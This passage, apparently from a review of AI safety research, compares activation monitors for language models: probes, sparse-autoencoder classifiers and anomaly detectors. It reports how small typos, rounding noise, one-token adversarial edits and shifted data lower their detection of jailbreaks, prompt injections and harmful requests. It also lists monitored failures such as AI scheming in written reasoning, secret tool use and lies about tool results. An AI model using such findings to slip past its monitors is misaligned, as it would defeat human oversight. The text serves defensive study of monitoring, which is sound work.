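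‖x′ − x‖ = 2R sin(θ/2)

so these shifts are 73% to 94% as long as the activation itself. A large shift is to be expected at that position, since the typo puts a different token there.

A typo's effect on the activations fades quickly, and about ten tokens later the change in angle was less than 15% of its size at the typo. A probe that reads only the last token of the user's message is therefore affected mainly by errors near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, a typo ten tokens before the end turned the last activation by 4.7°. Typing a slash instead of the final question mark, which happens on many keyboards when the shift key is missed, turned it by 26.4°. For comparison, the last activations of two unrelated prompts were 34.6° apart on average.

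To test how this affects detection, David and colleagues trained probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B to separate harmless requests from jailbreaks, scams, harmful requests and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack the model. The 168,440 examples came from 29 public datasets. They trained the probes on clean text, then tested them on text with up to five small errors at once, mostly near the end of the message, such as a typo in the last word or a missing full stop. These errors changed 3.3 characters per message on average.

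A linear probe on the last token caught 97.4% of malicious messages at a 1% FPR when the text was clean, and 85.4% when it had typing errors. This comparison already resets the threshold to keep the FPR at 1%, so recalibration can't recover the loss. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. An MLP probe on the same token lost 12.5 points of recall, compared with 12.0 for the linear probe, so its nonlinear boundary gave no protection.

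Reading more tokens did. The table gives the percentage-point change in recall at a 1% FPR. The last column is from a harsher test with a typo in every second word.

| Probe | Tokens it reads | Errors near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | last | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear on the mean activation | last 16 | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| MLP with mean pooling | whole message | −0.3 | −16.8 |
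| MLP with attention pooling | whole message | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MLP with maximum pooling | whole message | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Pooling almost removes the effect of errors near the end, because a few disturbed tokens count for little among many others. When errors occur everywhere, the choice of pooling rule matters. David and colleagues attribute the mean-pooled MLP's 16.8-point loss to averaging, which can't give disturbed tokens less weight, whereas attention and the maximum can. This probably explains part of the loss, but the linear probe in the second row also weights its 16 tokens equally and lost only 4.5 points. Unlike that probe, the MLP reads the whole message and transforms each token nonlinearly before averaging. The test included no linear probe that averages the whole message, so it can't separate the effects of these two differences.

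The harsher test is also less clearly a case of accidental change, because the monitored model itself often behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the models' answers with and without errors. It judged 82% to 96% of them equivalent for the bundle, depending on the model and the type of request, but only 50% to 76% for typos in every second word.

Developers who want to keep a single-token probe have two remedies. The first is to train it on text with random typing errors, which cut the loss from 12.0 points to 3.7. The second, which works better, relies on the effect of errors fading over later tokens. The system appends a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the user's message, reads the activation at the end of that text, and removes the text before the model answers. A probe retrained at this position caught 98.7% of malicious messages with errors near the end and 99.3% of those without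 errors. The extra computation took less than 4 milliseconds when the server handled one request at a time.

### Numerical noise

The same text can produce different activations. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because both sums round back to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. On graphics processors, the order often depends on the batch size, the number of texts processed together. The activations for a text can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

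In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained each probe under one numerical setting and tested it under the others. The settings varied in batch size (4, 8 or 16) and number format (32-bit or one of two 16-bit formats, of which bfloat16 rounds more coarsely). The study used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and 768 probes, which were logistic regressions and MLPs with one or three hidden layers. Each probe read a single token, either the last in the prompt or the 5th, 10th or 20th that the model generated.

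At the end of the prompt, changing the batch size in bfloat16 moved the typical activation by 0.5% to 1.3% of its length, depending on the model. By the formula above, a typo ten tokens away moves it by about 8%. Rounding noise was too small to matter much for the probes. Across all the changes of setting, about one in 1,300 verdicts (0.076%) at the end of the prompt changed. In the 32-bit format, changing the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

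Verdicts changed much more often once the model was generating text. At the 20th generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between two runs. When two candidate tokens have nearly the same probability, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and the text differs from then on. With bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the token at position 20 in a quarter of the texts. Only 0.15% of verdicts changed where the two runs had generated the same tokens, compared with 12.9% where the tokens differed. Most of the instability therefore came from differences in the generated text.

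Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other, so accuracy moved by only 0.31 points on average. A provider that measures only accuracy could miss that the same request gets a different verdict on a busy server.

The probe's design again made little difference. At generated tokens, the average change in accuracy was 0.33 points for logistic regression, 0.24 for the MLP with one hidden layer and 0.28 for the MLP with three. Khatri didn't test pooled probes. The two tasks, telling positive film reviews from negative ones and spotting spam in text messages, are also easier than detecting attacks. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they run at low false positive rates on examples closer to the decision boundary. Monitors that compare an activation with its nearest neighbours may also be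 more sensitive, since rounding in bfloat16 already changed some of the ten nearest neighbours at the end of the prompt.

### New data and misleading words

A probe's training data matters more when the kind of request changes than when typos or rounding alter the same kind of request. McKenzie and colleagues tested how well their high-stakes probes handle new kinds of requests, but not how well they withstand an attacker who adapts. GPT-4o wrote all the training examples, and the test data came from six outside datasets.

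The six probe designs all score tokens linearly and differ only in pooling, so the comparison doesn't test nonlinear probes. The three best designs were the mean, the attention probe and a softmax rule that weights each token by its own score, and they performed similarly. The attention probe did best on the development data, while the softmax rule did slightly better on the test data. Probes that read only the last token consistently did poorly. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on the test datasets, without training on any examples from them.

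Adding 32 labelled conversations from the target data, half of them high-stakes, improved the probes considerably. With more examples, the probes outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted to act as a judge. The synthetic examples still helped when 256 real ones were available.

McKenzie and colleagues also wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand and found that single words could mislead the attention probe. It classified a message about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after they deleted "emergency". They had tried to prevent this by removing training examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial", but the phrase "minor wound" could still lower the score in a serious situation.

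### Whitening against spurious cues

Words like these are spurious cues, which correlate with the label in the training data but aren't what the label is about. A probe is most likely to rely on a spurious cue that causes large differences between activations. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) explain why and propose a remedy in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*.

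In one simulated example, a genuine cue has a value near +1 or −1 and always matches the label. A spurious cue has a value near +5 or −5 and matches the label in 90% of the training data but only half of the test data. The remaining coordinates, up to a few thousand, are noise. Training a linear probe usually includes a penalty on the squared length of its weights. Moving the score by 1 takes a weight of 1 on the genuine cue, with a penalty of 1, or a weight of 0.2 on the spurious cue, with a penalty of 0.04. The penalty therefore favors the spurious cue. With enough noise coordinates, the probe can memorize the 10% of training examples where that cue is wrong, so it does very well in training and badly on the test data.

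Whitening removes this discount before the probe is fitted. It rotates the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Let λₖ be the variance of the data in the k-th of these directions and vₖ the probe's weight on the whitened coordinate. The ordinary penalty is then

‖w‖² = Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

which makes directions with a large variance cheap. A probe fitted to whitened activations has the penalty Σₖ vₖ² instead, so all directions cost the same, and the genuine cue wins because it fits every example. Holstege and colleagues prove a formula for the resulting weights when there are many examples and even more noise coordinates. With the numbers above and the small amount of noise they add to each cue, the genuine cue contributes about 0.97 to the size of the score and the spurious one about 0.02.

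Their results on real data are less uniform. On Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, whitening raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background by 13.5 points compared with untreated activations. Accuracy was also 23.6 points higher than with standardization, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation but leaves the correlations in place. Whitening also helped on photographs of faces, where hair colour was correlated with gender. It made no significant difference on the one text benchmark, where words like "not" were correlated with contradiction between two sentences.

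That last result is a reason for caution about activation monitors. The tests used two image models, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and two text models, BERT and DeBERTa, which classify text rather than generate it. None of the tasks was about safety. Whitening also relies on the large-variance cues being the spurious ones. If a language model represents harmfulness itself along a direction with large variance, whitening removes an advantage the probe should have kept. It also requires estimating the covariance matrix, which is as hard to do from a small sample as it is for a Mahalanobis detector.

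### Polynomial probes

Whitening keeps the boundary flat and changes which directions the probe prefers. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, instead make the boundary more flexible. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts from a linear probe on the mean activation z and adds terms of increasing order:

s(z) = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ, with k = 2, 3, …, N

Each uₖᵣ is a learned direction and each λₖᵣ a learned coefficient. Second-order terms are enough to separate harmful from harmless activations in the earlier example, where the harmful ones are near −5 and +5 and the harmless ones near 0. A score of x² − 10 is about 15 for both harmful groups and about −10 for the harmless one.

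Training starts with the linear probe and then fits one higher-order term at a time, leaving the earlier terms unchanged. A developer can therefore stop after any term and still have a working classifier. The system can also stop at a different term for each prompt, calculating further terms only when the score so far is close to the decision boundary.

Oldfield and colleagues compared these polynomial classifiers with linear probes and with MLP probes of the same size on four models with up to 30 billion parameters. All the probes used mean pooling, so pooling can't explain the differences. The polynomial classifiers matched or beat the MLPs. For some models and categories of harmful prompt, their accuracy was up to 10% higher than a linear probe's and up to 6% higher than an MLP's.

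These are gains in accuracy more than in robustness, because the training and test prompts both come from WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. Many of the prompts are adversarial, but their writers weren't trying to evade these probes. Unfamiliar activations are also a concern. Doubling an activation doubles its linear term but multiplies its third-order term by eight, so the least familiar inputs can get the most extreme scores. If the linear probe confidently classifies a harmful prompt as harmless, the system stops early and never calculates the terms that might have corrected the mistake.

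### How much nonlinearity, pooling and training data matter

David and colleagues also tested their five probes on new data. They trained on 28 of the 29 datasets, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset. Recall in the table is the average over the seven datasets with both harmful and harmless texts, with the threshold reset for each dataset. Accuracy covers all 29 datasets with a fixed threshold.

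| Probe | Recall at 1% FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 38.9% | 77.5% |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | 44.3% | 80.0% |
| MLP with mean pooling | 40.6% | 79.8% |
| MLP with attention pooling | 46.3% | 81.0% |
| MLP with maximum pooling | 44.3% | 82.1% |

The linear last-token probe had a recall of 97.4% on familiar datasets, so it lost 58 points on new ones. Some of this loss probably comes from how recall is measured, because the harmless texts in a single dataset may resemble the harmful ones more than those in a broad mixture do. One of the seven datasets also has only about 50 harmless texts, too few to set the threshold for a 1% FPR reliably. But accuracy, which doesn't depend on resetting the threshold, also fell from above 99% to around 80%.

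The averages don't show how sharply the probes' ranking changes between datasets. On one set of harmless requests to use software tools, the attention probe was right on 99.5% and the linear last-token probe on 7.3%. On a set of attacks hidden in the output of such tools, the linear probe caught every attack and the maximum-pooled probe caught 6.6%. All five probes wrongly flagged at least 97% of a set of long, harmless conversations involving tools.

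A possible reason is that 22 of the 29 training datasets are either entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe can do well in training by recognizing a dataset's style instead of a request's intent. Whitening the activations might help if style accounts for much of their variance, but David and colleagues only standardized them for their linear probes. Appending the fixed text raised the linear probe's recall on new data from 38.9% to 47.2%. Typing errors barely affected the probe on familiar data, but on new data they lowered its recall by 4.5 points with the appended text and 3.5 points without it.

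Among dense probes, nonlinearity matters less than pooling, and training data matters most. A nonlinear probe can be more accurate on familiar data, but an MLP was no more resistant than a linear probe to typos at the same token, and its advantage under rounding noise was less than a tenth of a point. Averaging the last 16 tokens reduced a linear probe's loss of recall by 11 points when there were errors near the end of the message, and improved its recall by 5 points on new data. Probes lost more than 50 points on unfamiliar datasets, where the best and worst designs were only 7 points apart. These figures come from one model and one collection of datasets, but McKenzie and colleagues' results on a much larger model also support collecting representative training examples before trying a more elaborate probe.

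## Sparse-autoencoder monitors compared with dense probes

Dense probes did worst on unfamiliar datasets, possibly because they had learned each training dataset's style. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to offer a way to avoid this. Because an SAE learns its latents from a huge amount of varied text, a latent that represents threats of violence should be active on any such threat, whether in a chat message or a film script. A classifier limited to such latents has fewer surface cues to use, so it should generalize better than a dense probe.

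### Tests on new kinds of text

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as spotting ungrammatical sentences and telling whether an athlete plays basketball. They mostly used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and read the last token's activation at layer 20. Eight of the tasks had a second test set that differed from the training data. Three of these sets changed the language of the text, two were harder versions of standard grammar and logical entailment tests, and three altered how names were written or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

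The SAE for these eight tasks had 131,000 latents, with about 114 active at a time. Logistic regression on the raw activations generalized better to the altered data than a classifier on the SAE's latents did. The comparison didn't include MLP probes, although Kantamneni and colleagues had used them as baselines elsewhere.

In one language task, the probe has to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", and the SAE has a latent for this phrase. This latent alone had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. It represented the English phrase more than the idea of a living room. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

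SAE probes also generalized poorly from English to other languages in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025). Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, used a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with 512,000 latents. They trained detectors of harassment and of violence on English text and tested them on other languages, then trained on single messages and tested on multi-turn conversations. In two of these four cases, SAE probes did worse on the new data than linear probes on the last token. The methods performed more similarly on the shift from messages to conversations.

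Tillman and Mossing compared probes that performed equally well on familiar data, so their result means that SAE probes lost more performance than dense probes on unfamiliar data. An SAE probe that did better than a dense probe on familiar data could still have matched it on unfamiliar data. Each detector's full test set had only 522 passages, so small differences are uncertain.

Tillman and Mossing got better results with a simpler change. They appended a question to each passage, asking whether it contained the kind of content they wanted to detect, and trained a linear probe on the last token of the prompt. This probe matched or beat the ordinary last-token probe in all four cases. It takes more compute, because the model has to process the reformatted passage as well as the original conversation.

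In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared linear, attention and SAE probes on tasks about a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Their score multiplies the share of positive cases a probe catches by the share of negative cases it lets through, so random guessing gets 0.25. They kept each probe's threshold fixed when testing on unfamiliar data. The table covers five of the tasks.

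| What the probe predicts | Training data → test data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model will soon stop reasoning | Varied tasks → maths puzzles | AUROC above 0.90 for all three probes |
| Whether a frustrated model will issue a command to delete itself | Varied tasks → maths puzzles | Linear and SAE probes had the best scores, but AUROC was similar for all three |
| Whether the reasoning will raise the model's stated confidence | Ethical dilemmas → maths puzzles | Scores near zero for all three |
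| Whether the model agreed only because the user stated a preference | Moral dilemmas → sarcasm | All three fell to about chance |
| Whether the model deferred to a "Stanford professor" | Exam questions → everyday physics | Attention probe best at 0.67; linear and SAE probes declined moderately |

No kind of probe consistently did best. In the first two tasks, SAE probes did better with the unfamiliar training data than with maths puzzles, and Ivanova and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the unfamiliar data. Some of the low scores also reflect thresholds that didn't suit the new data, since AUROC often fell less. Averaged over the seven main tasks, attention probes scored significantly above chance on unfamiliar data, and so did a classifier that only used word frequencies in the written reasoning. With only seven tasks, the ranking could easily change, but SAE probes showed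 no sign here of the advantage that concept-level latents were supposed to bring.

### Where SAE probes did well

Tillman and Mossing found that, on familiar data, SAE probes outperformed ordinary linear probes at detecting harassment, violence and false answers. But their SAE probe used the highest value of each latent across all tokens, while the ordinary probe read only the last token. They couldn't correct for this difference by giving the linear probe the highest value of each raw coordinate, because that made it worse, since a raw coordinate means little by itself.

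Attention probes are a fairer baseline for pooled SAE probes because both can use every token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat dense probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. Taking each SAE latent's highest value over all tokens raised this to 19.6%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they added attention probes and allowed either last-token or pooled probes on each side, so more than half of the SAE probes' apparent advantage had come from comparing them with a weak baseline.

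The number of tokens and layers a monitor reads also explains much of the success of *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026), which builds monitors from short logical rules, such as "latent A or latent B is active, and latent C is not". Across 24 tasks, rules averaging 3.8 latents had a mean accuracy of 80.5%, compared with 81.7% for a classifier that could use all 16,000 latents at one layer's last token. Rules restricted to that same layer and token were 7.6 points behind the classifier, so reading other tokens and layers recovered most of the difference. The best probe on raw activations was more accurate than either the rules or the classifier.

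SAEs had an advantage on one dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, where many labels were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. They then trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them on sentences whose labels were wrong. A single latent that was active on ungrammatical text did best, followed by a classifier on 128 latents, with logistic regression on raw activations well behind. A classifier that uses only one latent can barely fit the labelling errors, which may be why it did so well. But when Kantamneni and colleagues flipped random labels across their datasets, SAE probes had no advantage on average.

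*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that, in image models other than ResNet, classifiers on SAE features generalized better to shifted data than classifiers on the original activations. Tests on language models have mostly found the opposite.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

A dense probe can beat an SAE probe and still be unreliable. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study new combinations of concepts from a monitor's training data. These combinations are difficult because of superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions have to overlap.

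Suppose activations have two coordinates and the model represents three concepts. A threat adds (1, 0) to the activation, fiction adds (0, 1) and sport adds (−1, −1). In the training data, threats only appear in fiction, which gives (1, 1), and the harmless texts are fiction about sport, which gives (−1, 0). A difference-of-means probe with its boundary halfway between them has the score

s(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5

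The probe gives the threats a score of 2.5 and the harmless texts a score of −2.5. A threat in a text about sport has the activation (0, −1) and scores −1.5, so the probe misses it. The activation still contains the information that the text is a threat, because threat plus sport is the only way to make (0, −1) by adding positive amounts of at most two concepts.

A different flat boundary would have worked in this example, but the training data gave no reason to prefer it. When a model represents many concepts, there may be no suitable flat boundary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a model with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. Ignoring constant factors, the theory they cite implies that the activations need about 920 coordinates if the monitor can search for the right combination of concepts, but about 20,000 if it has to find each concept with a weighted sum. Many models'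 activations have around 4,000 coordinates.

An SAE's encoder applies one fixed formula, learned from the combinations of concepts in its training data, so it doesn't search for the concepts in each activation either. To test whether the lack of a search was the problem, Barin-Pacela and colleagues simulated activations with 50 to 10,000 concepts and withheld certain combinations from training. A search that used the true direction of every concept gave about 97% accuracy on the withheld combinations, whatever the number of concepts. With directions learned from data, the search reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. Classifiers on SAE latents had no consistent advantage over probes on raw activations.

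Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept the SAE's learned directions but replaced its encoder with a search. This barely helped because the directions themselves were wrong, which points to a more basic problem than a crude encoder. The alternative method also learned poor directions when there were thousands of concepts, so the problem isn't confined to SAEs.

It is unknown how often this defeats monitors of real models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public language benchmark that withholds combinations of concepts, so their tests on real activations used only ordinary data. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the search method averaged 95.8%, the linear probe 95.6% and the SAE classifier 94.6%.

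### How stable the latents are

An SAE monitor also needs its latents to stay much the same when a text changes slightly. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measure this by comparing the most active latents before and after a change. If I and I′ are the two sets, each with k latents, then

overlap = |I ∩ I′| / k

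A stable SAE has high overlap between nearly identical texts and low overlap between unrelated texts. Most texts in these tests had 5 to 30 tokens, and each change replaced or added only one token.

Li and colleagues test four scenarios. A change can aim to move the latents away from those of the original text or to make them resemble those of an unrelated text. For each aim, they examine the whole set of active latents in one scenario and a single chosen latent in the other.

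For harmful requests to Gemma-2-9B, the worst-case changes reduced the overlap with the original to between 20% and 30% and nearly doubled the overlap with an unrelated text. Li and colleagues could also switch more than 60% of the chosen latents, and about 90% when the aim was to turn them off. Turning latents off is the greater danger for a monitor that flags a text when a particular latent is active. The main exception was the least active latents, which they couldn't turn on, probably because many of those never become active on any text.

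Linear probes on the raw activations still detected nearly all the altered texts. Across three models and four datasets, the share they missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 2.3 for harmful requests. This comparison favors the probes, because the changes were designed to disturb the SAE. The result shows that the activations still contained the information the probes use, but not that a linear probe would withstand changes designed to disturb it.

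Ordinary rewording had a smaller effect. When GPT-4.1-mini replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and SAE. None of the individually chosen latents switched on or off, but these were the most and least active ones, which needed the largest change to switch. A monitor based on one strongly active latent may therefore still work after a synonym swap, but a classifier that uses many weakly active latents receives a different set of inputs.

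*At the Edge of Understanding* found that typing errors similarly switch on many extra latents in Llama-3.1-8B. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested 1,000 prompts on 27 SAEs and found stable patterns in such shifts, which differed between changes to the surrounding context and small edits to words or punctuation. A developer might be able to correct for a predictable shift, but would first have to measure it for each kind of change.

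### Why the latents don't generalize better

SAE classifiers may do worse on shifted data because they pick latents that match the label only by coincidence. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by having OpenAI's o1 model rank latents by relevance, based on their descriptions. Keeping only the most relevant of eight latents raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. These gains are small compared with the living-room latent's fall of 0.35. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a similar finding by Fomin, in which classifiers of malicious inputs lost 8 to 16 AUROC points on unseen datasets. SAE latents that revealed which dataset an input came from didn't explain the loss.

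Another explanation is the information lost to reconstruction error. Tillman and Mossing found some evidence for this when they classified film reviews from their last token. An SAE probe became competitive with a raw probe when it used the latents' values from before the SAE set most of them to zero. But this made no real difference when they pooled over all tokens. Lost information should also hurt performance on familiar data, yet the living-room latent was nearly perfect there.

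Feature splitting explains that latent better. An SAE may divide one concept among several latents, such as one per language. A classifier trained on English text then selects the English latents, which don't activate on French text. A dense probe can use any direction that the two languages share, even if the SAE has no latent for it.

A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general latent can stay inactive on some examples because a more specific latent covers them. A latent for weapons might be active on "rifle" and "sword" but not on "crossbow", because the SAE has a separate crossbow latent. A developer who tested the weapons latent on a few common words wouldn't notice the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues cite earlier work on absorption but didn't test whether it caused their results.

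A developer who chooses latents from too few examples can also pick irrelevant ones by chance. Suppose the developer has 16 harmful and 16 harmless examples, and 1,000 irrelevant latents are each active on a random tenth of texts. A given latent has about a 1.7% chance of being active on at least five of the harmful texts, and about an 18.5% chance (0.9¹⁶) of being active on none of the harmless ones. The chance of both is about 0.3%, so about three of the 1,000 latents will look like good detectors. But a shortage of examples can't be the main reason for the poor results on shifted data, because Kantamneni and colleagues used up to 1,024 training examples per task. They also varied the number from 2 to 1,024 on familiar data, and SAE probes gave no meaningful average benefit at any size.

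### Whether better SAEs or human checks would help

SAEs are a young technology, so these results may reflect poor SAEs rather than a flaw in the idea. Simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues partly support this explanation, since a method given the right directions generalized almost perfectly. But progress toward finding those directions has been slow. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better on familiar data, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

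More recent attempts have narrowed the gap without closing it. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changes SAE training to discourage shortcuts. This improved results on shifted data, but probes on raw activations still did better. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) monitors models' decisions about using software tools. In a preliminary comparison, raw-activation probes beat SAE probes on every reported accuracy measure for both models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. Larger models don't clearly solve the problem. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), latents from a 70-billion-parameter model classified text better than those from an 8-billion-parameter model on data similar to the SAE's training data, but the two performed about equally well on other data.

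Human checks could catch some mistakes in the latents' descriptions. For example, one latent recognized Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Checking the living-room latent against English text, though, would have found nothing wrong, because its description was accurate there. The developer would have needed to test it in French. But a developer who has collected labelled examples of the new kind of text can also use them to retrain a dense probe, as McKenzie and colleagues did successfully with only 32 examples.

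Readable latents are more clearly useful for finding flaws in training data. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent with an AUROC of 0.82 was mostly active on punctuation. The AI-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. Spanioli and David also found dataset shortcuts by reading their logical rules. Finding such flaws doesn't require an SAE, since Kantamneni and colleagues found the same punctuation problem by running a logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text. But if an SAE with labelled latents already exists, a developer can use it to find and fix flaws in the training data and still deploy a dense probe.

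## Anomaly detectors on failures they were not trained for

Developers can only collect training data for failures they have thought of. An anomaly detector needs no examples of failures, so in principle it could catch a new kind of failure the first time it occurs. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed this use in 2022 and called it mechanistic anomaly detection.

Anomaly detectors measure how unusual something is, which is different from how harmful it is. A detector fitted to English conversations may well flag a harmless knock-knock joke in Swahili. But if a user asks an assistant to create a playlist, the software returns an error, and the assistant replies that the playlist is ready, the detector may miss the lie because its wording is ordinary.

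### Models with two ways of answering

A fair test needs failures that researchers can label but keep out of the detector's training data. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) created such failures by fine-tuning models to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to apply a flawed rule when the name was Bob. For sums, Bob's rule accepts a result only if it equals the correct answer with 1 added to the first digit. A detector fitted to Alice's easy questions then had to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers only on easy questions. The best detectors had an average AUROC of 0.95.

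That figure overstated how well the detectors work. EleutherAI, the research group behind the test, later pointed out that a detector could succeed just by recognizing the name in the prompt, so it gave each role 16 names and tested the detectors on names absent from their training data. Johnston and colleagues, also at EleutherAI, found that this change made detection worse, or at least no better, on every dataset but one.

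They then compared several anomaly scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, including the Mahalanobis distance, the count of newly active SAE latents and the local outlier factor. The local outlier factor divides the density of normal data around an activation's nearest neighbours by the density around the activation itself, so a value well above 1 marks an isolated point. They also tried a normalising flow, a network that reshapes activations into a simple distribution to calculate how probable each one is. The table gives AUROC for Llama, with scores combined across layers.

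| Score | Addition | Squaring | City populations | Sentiment of reviews | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Local outlier factor | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Newly active SAE latents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Probability under the flow | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The choice of score hardly mattered, except for the flow. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of the SAE count. SAE latents led to the same distinctions, although EleutherAI had hoped they would make anomalies easier to find by separating the model's features. The flow may have done poorly because Johnston and colleagues trained it on data from the original model, before the fine-tuning that added Bob's rules. Measuring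 Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output raised the flow's average AUROC to 0.74.

The task mattered far more. On all five arithmetic tasks, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama, while on the other five it was close to chance or below it. In three of those five, Llama hadn't learned to answer differently for Bob on the test questions, so there was nothing to detect. Leaving out those three raises the average AUROC from 0.74 to 0.86. On the other two tasks, populations and sentiment, Llama had learned Bob's rules and detection still failed. On Mistral, the local outlier factor reached 0.99 for populations and 0.66 for sentiment, so a failure that is easy to detect in one model can be missed in another.

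Johnston and colleagues trace most of these differences to how far apart the two kinds of activation lie:

separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance

Here the μ's are the mean activations for Alice's and Bob's questions. No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. In EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's middle layer for populations, Alice's and Bob's questions separate along the direction with the most variance. In the plots for sentiment, true answers separate from false ones, but Alice's questions are mixed in with Bob's.

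A harmless change in the data can also hide a failure. In a set of science questions, the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Every test question was therefore unusual, whether Alice or Bob was supposed to be answering, and detectors on Mistral averaged 0.52. The population questions had the same flaw, yet detectors on Mistral did well on them. EleutherAI's plots suggest this was because the change from easy to hard questions mostly showed up in a different direction from the change from Alice to Bob.

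Two variations gave better results in some cases. The first let detectors also use the unlabelled test questions and look for directions in which these varied more than the normal data. This raised the average to 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. It suits a failure that occurs many times, but it can't catch the first instance. The second replaced activations with estimates of how much each part of the model affected the answer. On a logical inference task with Mistral, this raised the AUROC of the local outlier factor from 0.51 to 0.96. But averaged over all tasks, it was no better than using activations, and simply combining the two kinds of input brought no gain.

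### A benchmark of unforeseen failures

Bob's rules are artificial, and a simple cue in the prompt triggers them. Realistic failures are harder to test because companies train their monitors on large safety datasets, so it is difficult to find a failure the monitors weren't trained on. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own monitors on about 85,000 conversations labeled safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data and tested the monitors on those.

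Their starting point was a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They added a Mahalanobis detector that reads the guard model's last-layer activation at the last token and measures its distance from safe training conversations. A perplexity detector uses another language model, fine-tuned on safe conversations, and gives a high score when that model assigns low probabilities to the tokens in a conversation. It doesn't read activations, so it isn't an activation monitor. The combined score is

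S = S_guard + λ · S_anomaly

Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm, without using any of the seven new kinds. The table shows recall for monitors based on Gemma-2-9B at a 1% false positive rate on familiar safe conversations.

| Test set | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
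| Advice meant to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming in written reasoning | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Secret use of software tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Lies about tools and their results | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The result for controlling advice may overstate performance on new failures, because the guard model may have seen examples of this one in training. An automated check matched 7.8% of the guard model's training conversations to the description of this failure, compared with under 3% for each of the other six. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches to mistakes by the model that did the checking, but some could be real.

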